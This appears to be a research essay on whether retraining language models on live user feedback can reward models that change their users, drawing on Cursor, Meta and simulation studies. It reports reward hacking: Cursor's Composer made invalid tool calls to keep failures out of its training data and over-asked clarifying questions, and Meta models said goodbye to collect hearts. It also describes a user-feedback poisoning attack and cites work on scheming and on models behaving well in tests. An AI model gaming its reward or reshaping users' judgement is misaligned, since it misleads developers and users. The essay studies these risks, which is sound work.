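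That conclusion is plausible, but comparing recommenders at equal accuracy doesn't establish it. A uniform audience is easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the change in users, and two recommenders with the same accuracy may have reached it in different ways. The result also held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did. The researchers suspect that a rapid change in interests alters the prediction task too abruptly for the outer loop to benefit from it. The prisoner's dilemma is better evidence that selection favours influence, because cooperation there helps only through its effect on the next round. The recommender experiment suggests that the same thing can plausibly happen when influence is hard to separate from doing the job well.

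### From toy agents to language models

Each agent in the prisoner's dilemma had only one parameter to learn. It started at a random value centred on even odds, so about half the agents cooperated more often than they defected before training began. The outer loop only had to preserve a behaviour that was already common. The agents couldn't plan and had no representation of the future, which shows that a model can be selected for influence without either. But this also makes the test very different from a case where a chatbot develops a strategy for changing its users.

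*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) generalises the argument. It argues mainly that an AI system will tend to end up with internal patterns whose behaviour causes those patterns to be selected, whether or not the developer intended that. The post adds that this may not happen, because a model has to try a behaviour before training can reinforce it. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without exploiting certain flaws in their reward because they never came across them. The same limit applies to an outer loop. It could favour a casual remark about checking answers if some candidates happen to make it, but not an elaborate form of manipulation that no candidate has produced.

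The experiments also made influence unusually easy to reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always brings the same benefit exactly one round later. Real users respond differently from one another, often slowly, and for reasons unrelated to the model, so a company would need data from many users to detect a benefit of a few percentage points.

The selection was also unusually strong, with up to 1,000 agents and direct copying of parameters. A company that compares a handful of candidates after long training runs is closer to the conditions in which Krueger and colleagues found little cooperation. The effect of selection also depends on what the winner passes on. Cursor's cycle carries the parameters forward, as population-based training does, but the published description covers a single line of checkpoints, not a population. If a company keeps only the winner's training settings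 and restarts from an older checkpoint, as Meta's team does with Llama, the new model will have the winner's habits only if the settings or the data produce them again.

For reasons like these, Carlsmith expects outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent in many cases. He counts the process of researchers trying several learning algorithms and keeping the best one as a hazy outer loop, but thinks it is weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely training is to produce a model that schemes for power.

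A rough calculation partly supports him. Choosing one of eight candidates conveys at most three bits of information, enough to answer three yes-or-no questions. Fifteen such choices convey at most 45 bits, whereas a single gradient step adjusts billions of parameters. Forty-five bits are too few to build a sophisticated strategy from scratch, but one bit is enough to decide whether the next version makes a particular remark, provided the candidates differ on it and the remark affects which one is chosen. The weakness of selection is therefore a better argument against long-term scheming than against simple habits that make users easier to please.

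The amount of selection needed also depends on how strongly gradient descent counteracts it. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) discusses this for models that have come to pursue reward as a goal. If training episodes affect one another, a model that gives up reward now to gain more in later episodes earns less in the current one, so training weakens the tendency. For example, if several copies of a model worked on shared code and each was rewarded only for its own part, a copy that helped another would lose reward. If episodes are isolated, the model can't make this sacrifice during training, so training doesn't remove the tendency. According to the post, episodes in current training are mostly isolated, but this will probably change.

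The post also argues that developers' own testing could favour models with goals that extend beyond the current episode. Such a model gains from being deployed, so it has a reason to behave well in tests, whereas a model that seeks only the current reward has no reason to care what happens afterwards. The post tentatively estimates, by judgement rather than measurement, a 45% chance that a near-future reward-seeking model has goals beyond the current episode. This estimate concerns models with goals of their own, which the agents in the prisoner's dilemma didn't need.

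No one seems to have published a replication of these experiments with a large language model. The closest test is the planning-puzzle experiment by Corrêa and colleagues, in which each new generation of the model trained on the successful solutions of all earlier ones. By the fifth generation, the number of solved puzzles had roughly tripled in two of the three puzzle types and risen fivefold in the third.

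This shows that selection between deployments can change a language model substantially within a few rounds. It doesn't test whether selection favours influence on later data. A program judged each solution separately and the tasks stayed the same, so a solution got no credit for making later tasks easier. Corrêa and colleagues warn that when real users decide which outputs survive, their choices could work against a model's safety training, and that any bias in those choices could build up over generations.

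A direct test would give each of several copies of a language model its own group of simulated users, train each copy on its users' immediate ratings, and every few rounds replace the worst-rated copies with duplicates of the best-rated ones. As a control, the test could choose which copies to keep using ratings from new users who had never used a previous version, as in the earlier thought experiment.

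## Logs pooled over several versions can reward influence

Even if nobody compares trained models, a myopic learner can come to favour influence when it scores each action by its average reward over a long history in which its own behaviour has changed. If an action was common at times when the learner's earlier choices had made rewards high, its average will be high, even if it lowers the reward every time the learner takes it.

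Krueger and colleagues found a case of this in their version of the prisoner's dilemma, which a learner plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward in the current round by half a point and raises its reward in the next round by a full point. The learner was trained without a population or an outer loop.

### A single agent that learned to cooperate

The agent used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's value, called a Q-value. With a discount factor of zero, the Q-value was the average of all rewards the agent had received in rounds when it took that action. The agent couldn't observe its previous action, so it kept only two averages, one for cooperating and one for defecting. In 90% of rounds it took the action with the higher average, and in the rest it chose at random, so it took the higher-average action 95% of the time.

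In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, with both Q-values near −0.07. In the other 20, it learned to defect, with Q-values of about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000, though they had no proof that it would last forever.

These results depended on how Krueger and colleagues initialized the agent. They gave it one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and receiving −0.5, and set up the first round as if it had just cooperated. Without initialization of this kind, the agent always learned to defect.

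### How the averages mislead the agent

While the agent prefers cooperation, its previous action was cooperation 95% of the time. Cooperating then earns 0 in 95% of cases and −1 in the rest, an average of −0.05. Defecting earns 0.5 in 95% of cases and −0.5 in the rest, an average of 0.45. While the agent prefers defection, cooperating averages −0.95 and defecting averages −0.45, close to the values in the 20 runs that ended in defection.

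Defecting is therefore half a point better in both phases. But if the agent spends 500 rounds in each phase, the pooled averages point the other way:

| | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| While cooperation prevails | −0.05 (475 rounds) | 0.45 (25 rounds) |
| While defection prevails | −0.95 (25 rounds) | −0.45 (475 rounds) |
| All 1,000 rounds | −0.095 | −0.405 |

Most of the cooperation took place when rewards were high anyway, and most of the defection when they were low. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group can vanish or reverse in the pooled data.

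Let q_C be the share of cooperating rounds that came right after cooperation, and q_D the same share for defecting rounds. The average for cooperating then exceeds the average for defecting by

(q_C − q_D) − 0.5

The two averages are equal when the shares differ by 50 percentage points. In the runs that kept cooperating, Q-values of −0.07 imply shares of 93% and 43%. An agent with these shares cooperates in 86% of rounds, which fits the 80–90% that Krueger and colleagues observed. They also rotated agents among separate environments, so that an agent's reward depended on what another agent had done. With rotation, no agent ended up mostly cooperating.

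The calculation also suggests why the agent's early experience matters. If each phase is long, cooperating has the higher pooled average when cooperative phases make up between about 6% and 94% of the history. Below 6%, defecting looks better, so an agent with too little early experience of successful cooperation keeps defecting, and the cooperative share shrinks further. Above 6%, the share grows until about 94%, where defecting begins to look better again.

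### Why the agent keeps switching

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and its exploration fades out, it can converge only to a policy whose actions are the best available given that policy. In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting is half a point better under any fixed policy, so the learner could converge only to constant defection. Exploration never faded out in the experiment, but similar reasoning applies. If the agent stuck to cooperating, its occasional defections would keep scoring well until their average score overtook that of cooperation.

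Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed what happens next when two Q-learners play a prisoner's dilemma against each other:

1. While both cooperate, each occasionally tries defecting and does well, so its estimate for defection rises.
2. One of them starts to prefer defection, and the other soon follows. They now defect in almost every round, so the poor results quickly lower both estimates for defection.
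3. They rarely try cooperating during this phase. Its estimate stays close to what cooperation earned when both did it, so they return to cooperating.

They proved, for a continuous-time approximation with identical starting estimates, that this pattern can persist if exploration is rare enough. It can also occur with a discount factor of zero. In a simple pricing game, two sellers that always charged the price with the better estimate could stay at the higher price. They converged on the lower price if they updated both estimates every round, using what the other price would have earned, so the problem comes from learning only about the action taken.

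### Why comparing a single round can favour cooperation

The same correlation helps explain why population-based training produced some cooperation even at an interval of 1, when it ranks agents by their reward in a single round. An agent's reward in that round partly reflects what it did in the previous one. An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability p earns 0.5p − 0.5 per round on average, so agents that cooperate more tend to rank higher.

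Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five cooperating agents and no inner loop. After every round, the algorithm replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best. Suppose agent 1 switches to defecting:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 replaces agent 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 replaces agent 1 |
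| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 1 |

Under the paper's rules, defection dies out, and all five agents are cooperating again by round 6. The paper describes a repeating cycle, but its account stops after round 2. Defecting puts an agent at the top for one round, long enough for the algorithm to copy it once. After that, defectors earn less than cooperators.

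### From one agent's memory to a company's logs

Krueger and colleagues didn't study pooled logs from deployed products, but their mechanism suggests that such logs could have the same bias. In the earlier chatbot example, the remark that discourages checking costs one point of approval, and users who have stopped checking approve of five points more answers. Suppose version 1 made the remark in 10% of its answers and version 2 in 90%, and version 2's users had stopped checking. With 100,000 ratings per version, the approval rates are:

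| | With the remark | Without the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 69% of 10,000 | 70% of 90,000 |
| Version 2 | 74% of 90,000 | 75% of 10,000 |
| Both versions | 73.5% | 70.5% |

A reward model trained on the pooled ratings, with no information about versions or users' habits, would add three points for the remark. Training version 3 against that reward model would make the remark more common, even if the training counted only the immediate reward for each answer.

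In the logs of versions 1 to k, the apparent advantage of a behaviour is

Δ(q₁ − q₀) − c

where c is its immediate cost and Δ is how much higher changed users rate any answer. The shares q₁ and q₀ are the proportions of answers with and without the behaviour that went to changed users. In the example this gives 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) − 1 = 3. The remark starts to look beneficial once the two shares differ by more than 20 percentage points.

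This bias arises only if the behaviour is more common in answers to users who have changed, so the effect on users has to appear while the behaviour is still common. If version 2 made the remark but users stopped checking only after version 3 had dropped it, the pooled logs would favour answers without the remark.

Pooled logs reward influence only if the training method also compares ratings from users in different states. When an annotator ranks two answers to the same conversation, as Meta's annotators do, the annotator's habits affect the judgment of both answers and largely cancel out. Changes in users' habits don't cancel out this way when the method compares thumbs-up rates from different months.

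Behaviours that don't influence anyone can also look good in pooled logs. If version 2 happened to use more emoji, emoji would look good too. But if a later version kept the emoji and dropped the remark, users would eventually start checking again and the emoji would lose their apparent advantage. The remark is different because it helps cause the drop in checking that makes both look good.

Training on all past data helped with stability in the theory of retraining, but that theory assumes the developer can calculate any candidate's loss on any data point. With ratings, the developer learns only what a user thought of the answer they saw, much as the Q-learner learned only about the action it took.

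### Random variation within the latest version

Suppose the latest version adds the remark at random, with the same probability for every user. Earlier remarks will have changed some users, but those users are no more likely than others to get the next one. So q₁ equals q₀ in that version's log, and the first term of the formula is zero. This leaves only the remark's true immediate effect, a loss of one point.

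Random choice within each version isn't enough if the developer pools logs from versions that used different probabilities. Both versions in the table could have chosen at random, one with a probability of 10% and the other with 90%. Companies face the same problem in ordinary experiments. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) explains that results can be biased if a company changes the share of users who get each treatment while something else that affects the outcome is also changing. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*, a paper from Microsoft, reports that Simpson's paradox makes it easy to pick the wrong winner when a company introduces a treatment gradually.

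A developer can still use older logs by comparing answers within each version and then averaging the differences. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, discuss this method, called stratification, for recommender logs. Stratification works only if the logs record whatever confounds the comparison. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, showed that existing diagnostics for logged feedback can't detect an unrecorded confounder.

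*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of the argument about pooled logs. In a simulated A/B test, one recommender used two features of each user and the other used only one. When both trained on a combined log, the simpler recommender made some wrong choices and got fewer clicks for as long as the test ran. Training each on its own log solved the problem but left each with less data.

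In another simulation, the simpler recommender replaced the more complex one and trained on the previous day's log. It did badly on its first day because the choices in that log depended on a feature it didn't use. It recovered the next day, once it could train on its own log. So even the latest log can be misleading if its choices weren't random and the new model doesn't account for what they depended on. These simulations support the statistical part of the argument, but the confounding factor was a fixed feature of the users, not a change the recommender had caused.

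Research on pricing suggests that the random variation has to continue. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studied sellers that estimate demand from their entire history of prices and sales but ignore rivals' prices. The sellers began with independent random prices and then always charged whatever looked most profitable. If their initial prices were similar and on the same side of the competitive level, their later prices moved together. Each seller's high prices then coincided with rivals' high prices, so raising prices seemed to lose fewer customers than it did. Prices ended up above the competitive level, in some cases as high as a monopolist would charge.

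In Light and Wang (2026), *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, sellers keep varying their prices at random and update them using only the latest batch of data. If the sellers vary their prices independently, prices converge to the competitive level under suitable conditions on demand. If the variations are correlated and sellers can't see their rivals' prices, the bias can return. Rivals' prices correspond to users' habits in the chatbot case, although a seller's own past prices don't create them as directly.

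Discarding old data can also cause problems. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a maze where a signal at the start indicated which of two goals was correct. Once an agent always took the same path for each signal, it could forget the signal and rely on its location, and it failed when the researchers forced it onto the other path. Agents avoided this habit when they learned from their last 100,000 experiences, but not when they used only the last 10,000. Random actions also helped in the maze, but in another test they weren't always enough. A developer who trains only on the latest version's log therefore needs that version to give varied answers, including some that the developer expects to be worse.

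## Language models retrained on live users

Most companies release a new language model every few months, but Cursor updates some of its models several times a day, each time training on programmers' reactions to the previous version. If one version changes how programmers react for a week, Cursor will train dozens of later versions on those changed reactions.

### Tab and the option of withholding a suggestion

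Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

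0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the possibility of showing more suggestions elsewhere in the code, so it covers slightly more than a single keypress.

The training algorithm needs users' reactions to the current model, so Cursor has to deploy each checkpoint before the next training step. Deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

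Together, these two figures leave the number of accepted suggestions almost unchanged. Suppose users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions and users would accept 38.4% of them, which is again about 30. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49. If training had mainly made programmers easier to please, we would expect them to accept more suggestions in total. The figures fit better with a model that learned when to withhold a suggestion, as Cursor intended. They don't rule out a change in the users, because Cursor published nothing on how the same people respond to similar suggestions over time.

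### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer handles larger tasks, editing files and running commands. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding environments. Cursor added training on live users because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers. By March 2026, the company could complete the cycle from logged reactions to a new release in about five hours. Each round uses billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions. Before each release, Cursor runs tests that include its own benchmark, CursorBench.

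Jackson and colleagues report A/B results for Composer 1.5. The rate at which the model's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

An edit can stay in the code because it is good or because nobody checked it. If a confident summary led programmers to skip their review, more edits would survive and fewer people would complain. Because this would happen within a single interaction, even myopic training could reinforce the confident summary. Nobody has reported this behaviour in Composer, but it would look like a real improvement if measured only by edit survival and complaints.

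### Changing the records and changing the people

Cursor found two ways in which Composer raised its reward without doing better work. In the first, Composer exploited a rule about tool calls, which are the model's requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail, which kept those failures out of the training data.

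Discarded examples have no direct effect on the parameters, so training probably made broken calls more common by making the alternatives less common. Suppose that on a hard task Composer makes a proper attempt 90% of the time and a broken call 10% of the time. A proper attempt scores +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. If 80% of attempts fail, their average score is −0.6, and training makes them rarer. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so broken calls become more common even though they are never rewarded. On an easy task, where most attempts succeed, the opposite happens. Composer had in effect acquired a way to avoid being scored when the expected score was negative, an option Cursor had given Tab on purpose. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

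In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many, and without intervention the model would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

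Both exploits changed which feedback Cursor recorded. The chatbot in the earlier example, which discourages checking, instead changes the people who give the feedback. Keeping a failure out of the records raises the reward immediately, so myopic training is enough to teach it. It would work equally well if every user were new, and it stops working once the developer fixes the records. A change in people can reduce the reward now and raise it several versions later, and correcting the data pipeline will not reverse it. Cursor's experience shows that training on live users can teach a model to exploit gaps in how feedback is recorded, but it provides no evidence that such training teaches a model to change its users.

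Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training because real users are trying to get something done and react badly when the model doesn't help, so each exploit serves as a bug report. The argument is reasonable for broken tool calls, but it doesn't cover changes in users' standards, since people who no longer check the code will complain less.

### Hearts and farewells at Meta

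A model can also improve its feedback by changing when users react. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained models for Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team trained a classifier on a million logged replies to predict hearts, then added its predictions to a reward for helpfulness and safety. They compared three models on live users, with at least a million prompts for each:

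| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. It came with a clear loss on the team's own measure of helpfulness.

Users often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model without that reward, and the one with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every reply. Ending the conversation created the situation in which users tend to give hearts, without changing them in any lasting way.

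Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a chatbot might plausibly change what people want from it over several weeks. However, the experiment covered one round of training and compared only how often people reacted, so it can't show whether that happened.

Training credited only the immediate reaction, but Meta chose hearts as the reward partly because they were associated with users coming back. When hearts made up 10 percentage points more of a new user's first-day feedback, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. A company that repeatedly revised its reward based on its association with users returning would be running a slow outer loop around training.

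Nie and colleagues, the team behind Meta's social chatbots, had similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. They found that users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and they link this pattern to the one OpenAI reported in ChatGPT. Users also skipped early clarifying questions and rated the final answer, so the classifiers that predicted user reactions favoured long answers over questions. For reasons like these, the team decided against using the predictions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

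The classifiers also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. This could matter for influence across versions, because if an earlier version had made a user easier to please, later versions' replies to that user would score higher. Meta's method limits the problem by comparing several candidate replies to the same conversation, all of which benefit equally from a satisfied user. But the method also discards the best reply if its score is below a threshold. If predicted reactions count towards that score, conversations with satisfied users will pass more often and supply more of the training data.

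### What earlier versions leave in the logs

A model version can influence later versions without changing anyone's preferences, because its replies become part of the conversations they train on. Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from their reward model's input, so the model couldn't reward them directly. The average number of emoji still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The team attributes the increase to the training conversations, since language models tend to imitate the style of earlier turns.

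Meta's results also show how quickly the training data go out of date. In one A/B test, the team compared two models trained from the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. The model trained on the newer conversations scored 10.6% higher on depth of engagement and 1.6% higher on breadth. This could mean that users had changed, but the two sets of conversations also contained replies from different models.

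Judging by the reward models' accuracy, the conversations probably changed more than the annotators' standards did. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices with 72.5% accuracy on what was then the latest batch of logged conversations, but with only 56–58% accuracy on the next three batches. By the end of December, a reward model trained on all the batches scored about 74–75% on each of them. If annotators had come to prefer the opposite of what they preferred in September, adding the new data should have made the old choices harder to predict. However, the annotators were trained staff following stable guidelines, so we can infer little from this about ordinary users.

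### A year of updates with users who cannot change

Companies have published little about the long-term effects of frequent updates. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated both the users and up to a year of nightly training. The rules for the users' reactions stayed the same within each experiment.

In the main experiments, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters did 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online store. Each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. When the judge used the true outcome, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 15 to 64 out of 100 within two weeks, and was 61 after a year. When the model judged its own attempts after reading the users' reactions, its average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

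Kongsilp also tried a separate judge, a frozen model that read only the user's request and reaction. One version of this judge mistook polite thanks for praise. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on one to three failures that the judge had misread this way on the first night, and its score fell almost to zero. In these runs, the model largely stopped buying anything, and polite users kept thanking it for trying.

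An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at least 90% of the attempts they trained on were successes. Kongsilp doesn't know why. These runs trained on only about two examples a day, but other runs with even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks.

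In a second set of experiments, the model handled customer service requests, and customers couldn't see whether it had done what they asked. The judge correctly recognized their thanks, but the model had failed in 80% of the conversations the judge accepted. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved fell from 23% to 4%.

The simulation kept what users would approve of fixed, so changes in approval can't explain any of this decline. Each night's training changed the next day's attempts, so a few bad examples early on could shape everything that followed. A company that saw a similar trend in a product couldn't conclude from it that its users had changed. The models were very small, and most of what the shopping model learned was to complete a purchase, so larger models may decline more slowly or not at all.

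### How few raters it takes

Since only 0.1% of replies receive hearts, a model could shift its feedback by changing a small minority of its users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers was able to make a model repeat false claims or write insecure code for everyone. This took only a few hundred interactions and hardly changed the model's score on a general knowledge test.

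The researchers tested this on small open models with datasets that imitated user feedback, so the result doesn't show how well the attack would work against a large product with filters. The attack was also deliberate, and all the votes favoured one specific behaviour. Users who had gradually become less critical would rate many different answers higher, so training would favour any one of them much less strongly.

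Developers have good reasons to keep using feedback from ordinary people despite such risks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 user criticisms from real conversations and had language models revise the criticised answers. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the criticism and 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its judgements on the real conversations agreed only weakly with human annotators'.

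The researchers had first filtered out about half of the criticisms because they reflected only one person's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. A company that trains one model on everybody's reactions also has to separate personal wishes from criticisms that apply more widely. Leaving this to an AI judge introduces other errors. When only the large model's revision with feedback had solved the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time.

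### Which products meet the conditions

Many companies collect the data needed to retrain language models on live users. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examines 32 AI products and features that ask users for feedback, though companies that ask for feedback don't necessarily train on it.

For one version's influence on users to benefit a later version, the same users have to come back and the change in them has to last. For training to favour the influence, it also has to credit the later benefit to the behaviour that caused it. The published descriptions suggest the following:

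| Product | Time between versions | Do users return and stay changed? | How far does the credit reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5–2 hours | Very likely, even for brief changes | One suggestion and perhaps the next few |
| Cursor Composer | About 5 hours | Very likely, even for brief changes | Usually feedback within an hour |
| Meta's social chatbots | About a month on average | Only if changes last for weeks | One reply in training, a week in release tests |
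| Meta AI with hearts | One round only | Unknown | One reply |

The third column is inferred from how people use these products, not measured. A programmer who reviews code less carefully for a week will use about 34 successive Composer checkpoints in that time. Short cycles therefore make it easy for an effect on users to outlast the version that caused it. But if the behaviour behind the effect slightly lowers the immediate reward, short cycles also give training about 34 chances that week to make it rarer.

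Cursor's published method has no obvious way to reward a model for influencing future feedback. Cursor trains a single series of checkpoints, almost entirely on users' reactions to the latest one, so it doesn't compare models that serve separate groups of users or pool old logs. A habit that Composer picks up from live users may also disappear when Cursor changes the underlying model. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company has relied on open-weight models from the Chinese lab Moonshot and is now training new ones from scratch.

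Two of Cursor's plans could change this assessment. The company expects Composer to work on longer tasks and receive feedback every few hours or less often, so each reward would cover a longer period. It is also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would give it several models, each used and shaped by a different organisation's staff. If Cursor copied the most successful models to other organisations, it would be selecting among them in the way that favoured influence in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. It hasn't announced plans to do so.

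For other products, too little has been published to judge how far ahead training assigns credit. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that decides which of several models answers a question. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include users' preferences, measured correctness and how often users switch models manually. Fewer switches could mean that the router has improved or that users have given up correcting it.

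The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that learns from viewers' reactions to its own recommendations. In an A/B test, training on these reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model's predictions. The developers prefer real reactions because a recommender can exploit errors in a reward model. Training on real reactions avoids that problem, but it doesn't protect against the recommender changing what viewers want.

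None of these developers reported whether users had changed. An ordinary A/B test can't detect such a change, because random assignment gives both groups the same history with earlier versions. A developer could instead keep a random group of users on an old checkpoint for several months while everyone else received the updates, then show both groups the same answers and compare their ratings. A difference would show that the newer versions had changed how people judge answers, but not that training had favoured those versions because of this effect.

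## Choosing which version to release

Companies that release a new chatbot every few weeks or months often build several candidates, test them and pick one. The release decision is an outer loop, though it runs far more slowly than the one in population-based training.

### What selection needs

Repeated releases can make models more influential only if the candidates differ in how much they change their users. If every candidate tells people not to bother checking answers, choosing among them can't make the remark rarer or more common. The candidates that change users more also have to win more often, though the company need not know why they win. Finally, some of the winner's influence has to reach the next set of candidates, which can happen in several ways:

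- Parameters: if the company continues training from the winner, the next candidates start with its habits.
- Logs: the winner serves most users, so its conversations make up much of the next training set.
- Reward models: a reward model trained on ratings from the winner's users carries their current tastes into later training, even if that training starts from an older checkpoint.
- Training recipes: if the winner's recipe included an extra reward, later recipes will probably keep it.

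In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI describes testing many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combining them into one updated model. Each update starts from a pre-trained base model and goes through new post-training. Habits would therefore pass from one update to the next mainly through the training recipe and example answers, some of them written by existing models.

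### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders face a similar problem when they want to know how much a herd will change if they breed only from the best animals. Their standard formula is the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents are above average in some trait. Heritability is the share of that difference their offspring keep, and the response is the change in the average from one generation to the next.

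For chatbots, let the trait be influence on users, measured in standard deviations among the candidates. Suppose a company tests ten candidates and releases the one with the highest score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten lies on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The company ranks candidates by score and not by influence, so the winner's lead in influence is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two, it is 0.77. If the next candidates inherit half of that, the response is

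0.5 × 0.5 × 1.54 ≈ 0.38 standard deviations per release

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If the spread among candidates stayed the same, five releases at this rate would raise the average candidate's influence by 1.9 standard deviations, above that of 97% of the original candidates. The correlation and the inherited share are invented, and nobody seems to have measured either for a chatbot.

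The formula follows from a more general one, the Price equation. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) writes it as

w̄Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where z is the trait, w is the number of descendants, and bars mark averages. If a company keeps one of n candidates, w is n for the winner and 0 for the others, so w̄ is 1. The covariance then equals the winner's lead over the average, S. The other term measures how the descendants differ from the winner. If they keep only a share h of its lead, they fall short of it by (1 − h)S, and the total change is S − (1 − h)S = hS.

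The Price equation also covers changes that training makes to every descendant, whichever candidate was chosen. If a developer adds a reward for thumbs up, all the new candidates may flatter users more, and that shared change can easily matter more than the choice among them.

Selection becomes much weaker with few candidates and fresh training:

| Candidates | Correlation with influence | Share inherited | Response per release | Releases needed for one standard deviation |
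|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | about 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 | about 5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.08 | about 13 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 | about 118 |

These are averages, and the outcome of a single release depends heavily on luck. With a correlation of 0.5, the winner is less influential than the average candidate about one time in five if there are ten candidates, and about one time in three if there are three. A noisy test lowers the correlation further.

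Influence can also increase without helping a candidate win, if it tends to occur together with something the company wants. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a small artificial reinforcement learning problem. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the researchers gave the actions another trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked the change closely. So even if chatbots became more influential from release to release, this wouldn't prove that influence had helped them win.

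### Why a release test can reward influence

In an ordinary A/B test, each user stays with one version. What that version does on Monday can affect the user's ratings on Friday, and those ratings count toward that version's results. If the company picked a version at random for each request, the versions would share the effect. The ordinary test therefore partly measures influence on users' later behaviour, even if every candidate's training was strictly myopic.

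How much it measures depends on its length. Take the remark that discourages checking, which costs one point of approval and gains five once a user has stopped checking. Suppose the share of users who have stopped rises steadily from zero to 100% over 30 days. The average approval rates are then:

| Length of test | Average share who have stopped checking | Candidate with the remark | Candidate without it |
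|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 12% | 69.6% | 70% |
| 12 days | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| 28 days | 47% | 71.3% | 70% |

Developers reject the remark if they test for one week but select it if they test for four. They usually have good reasons to prefer longer tests, which reveal harms that take time to appear, but a longer test also gives a model's influence on later feedback more time to improve its results.

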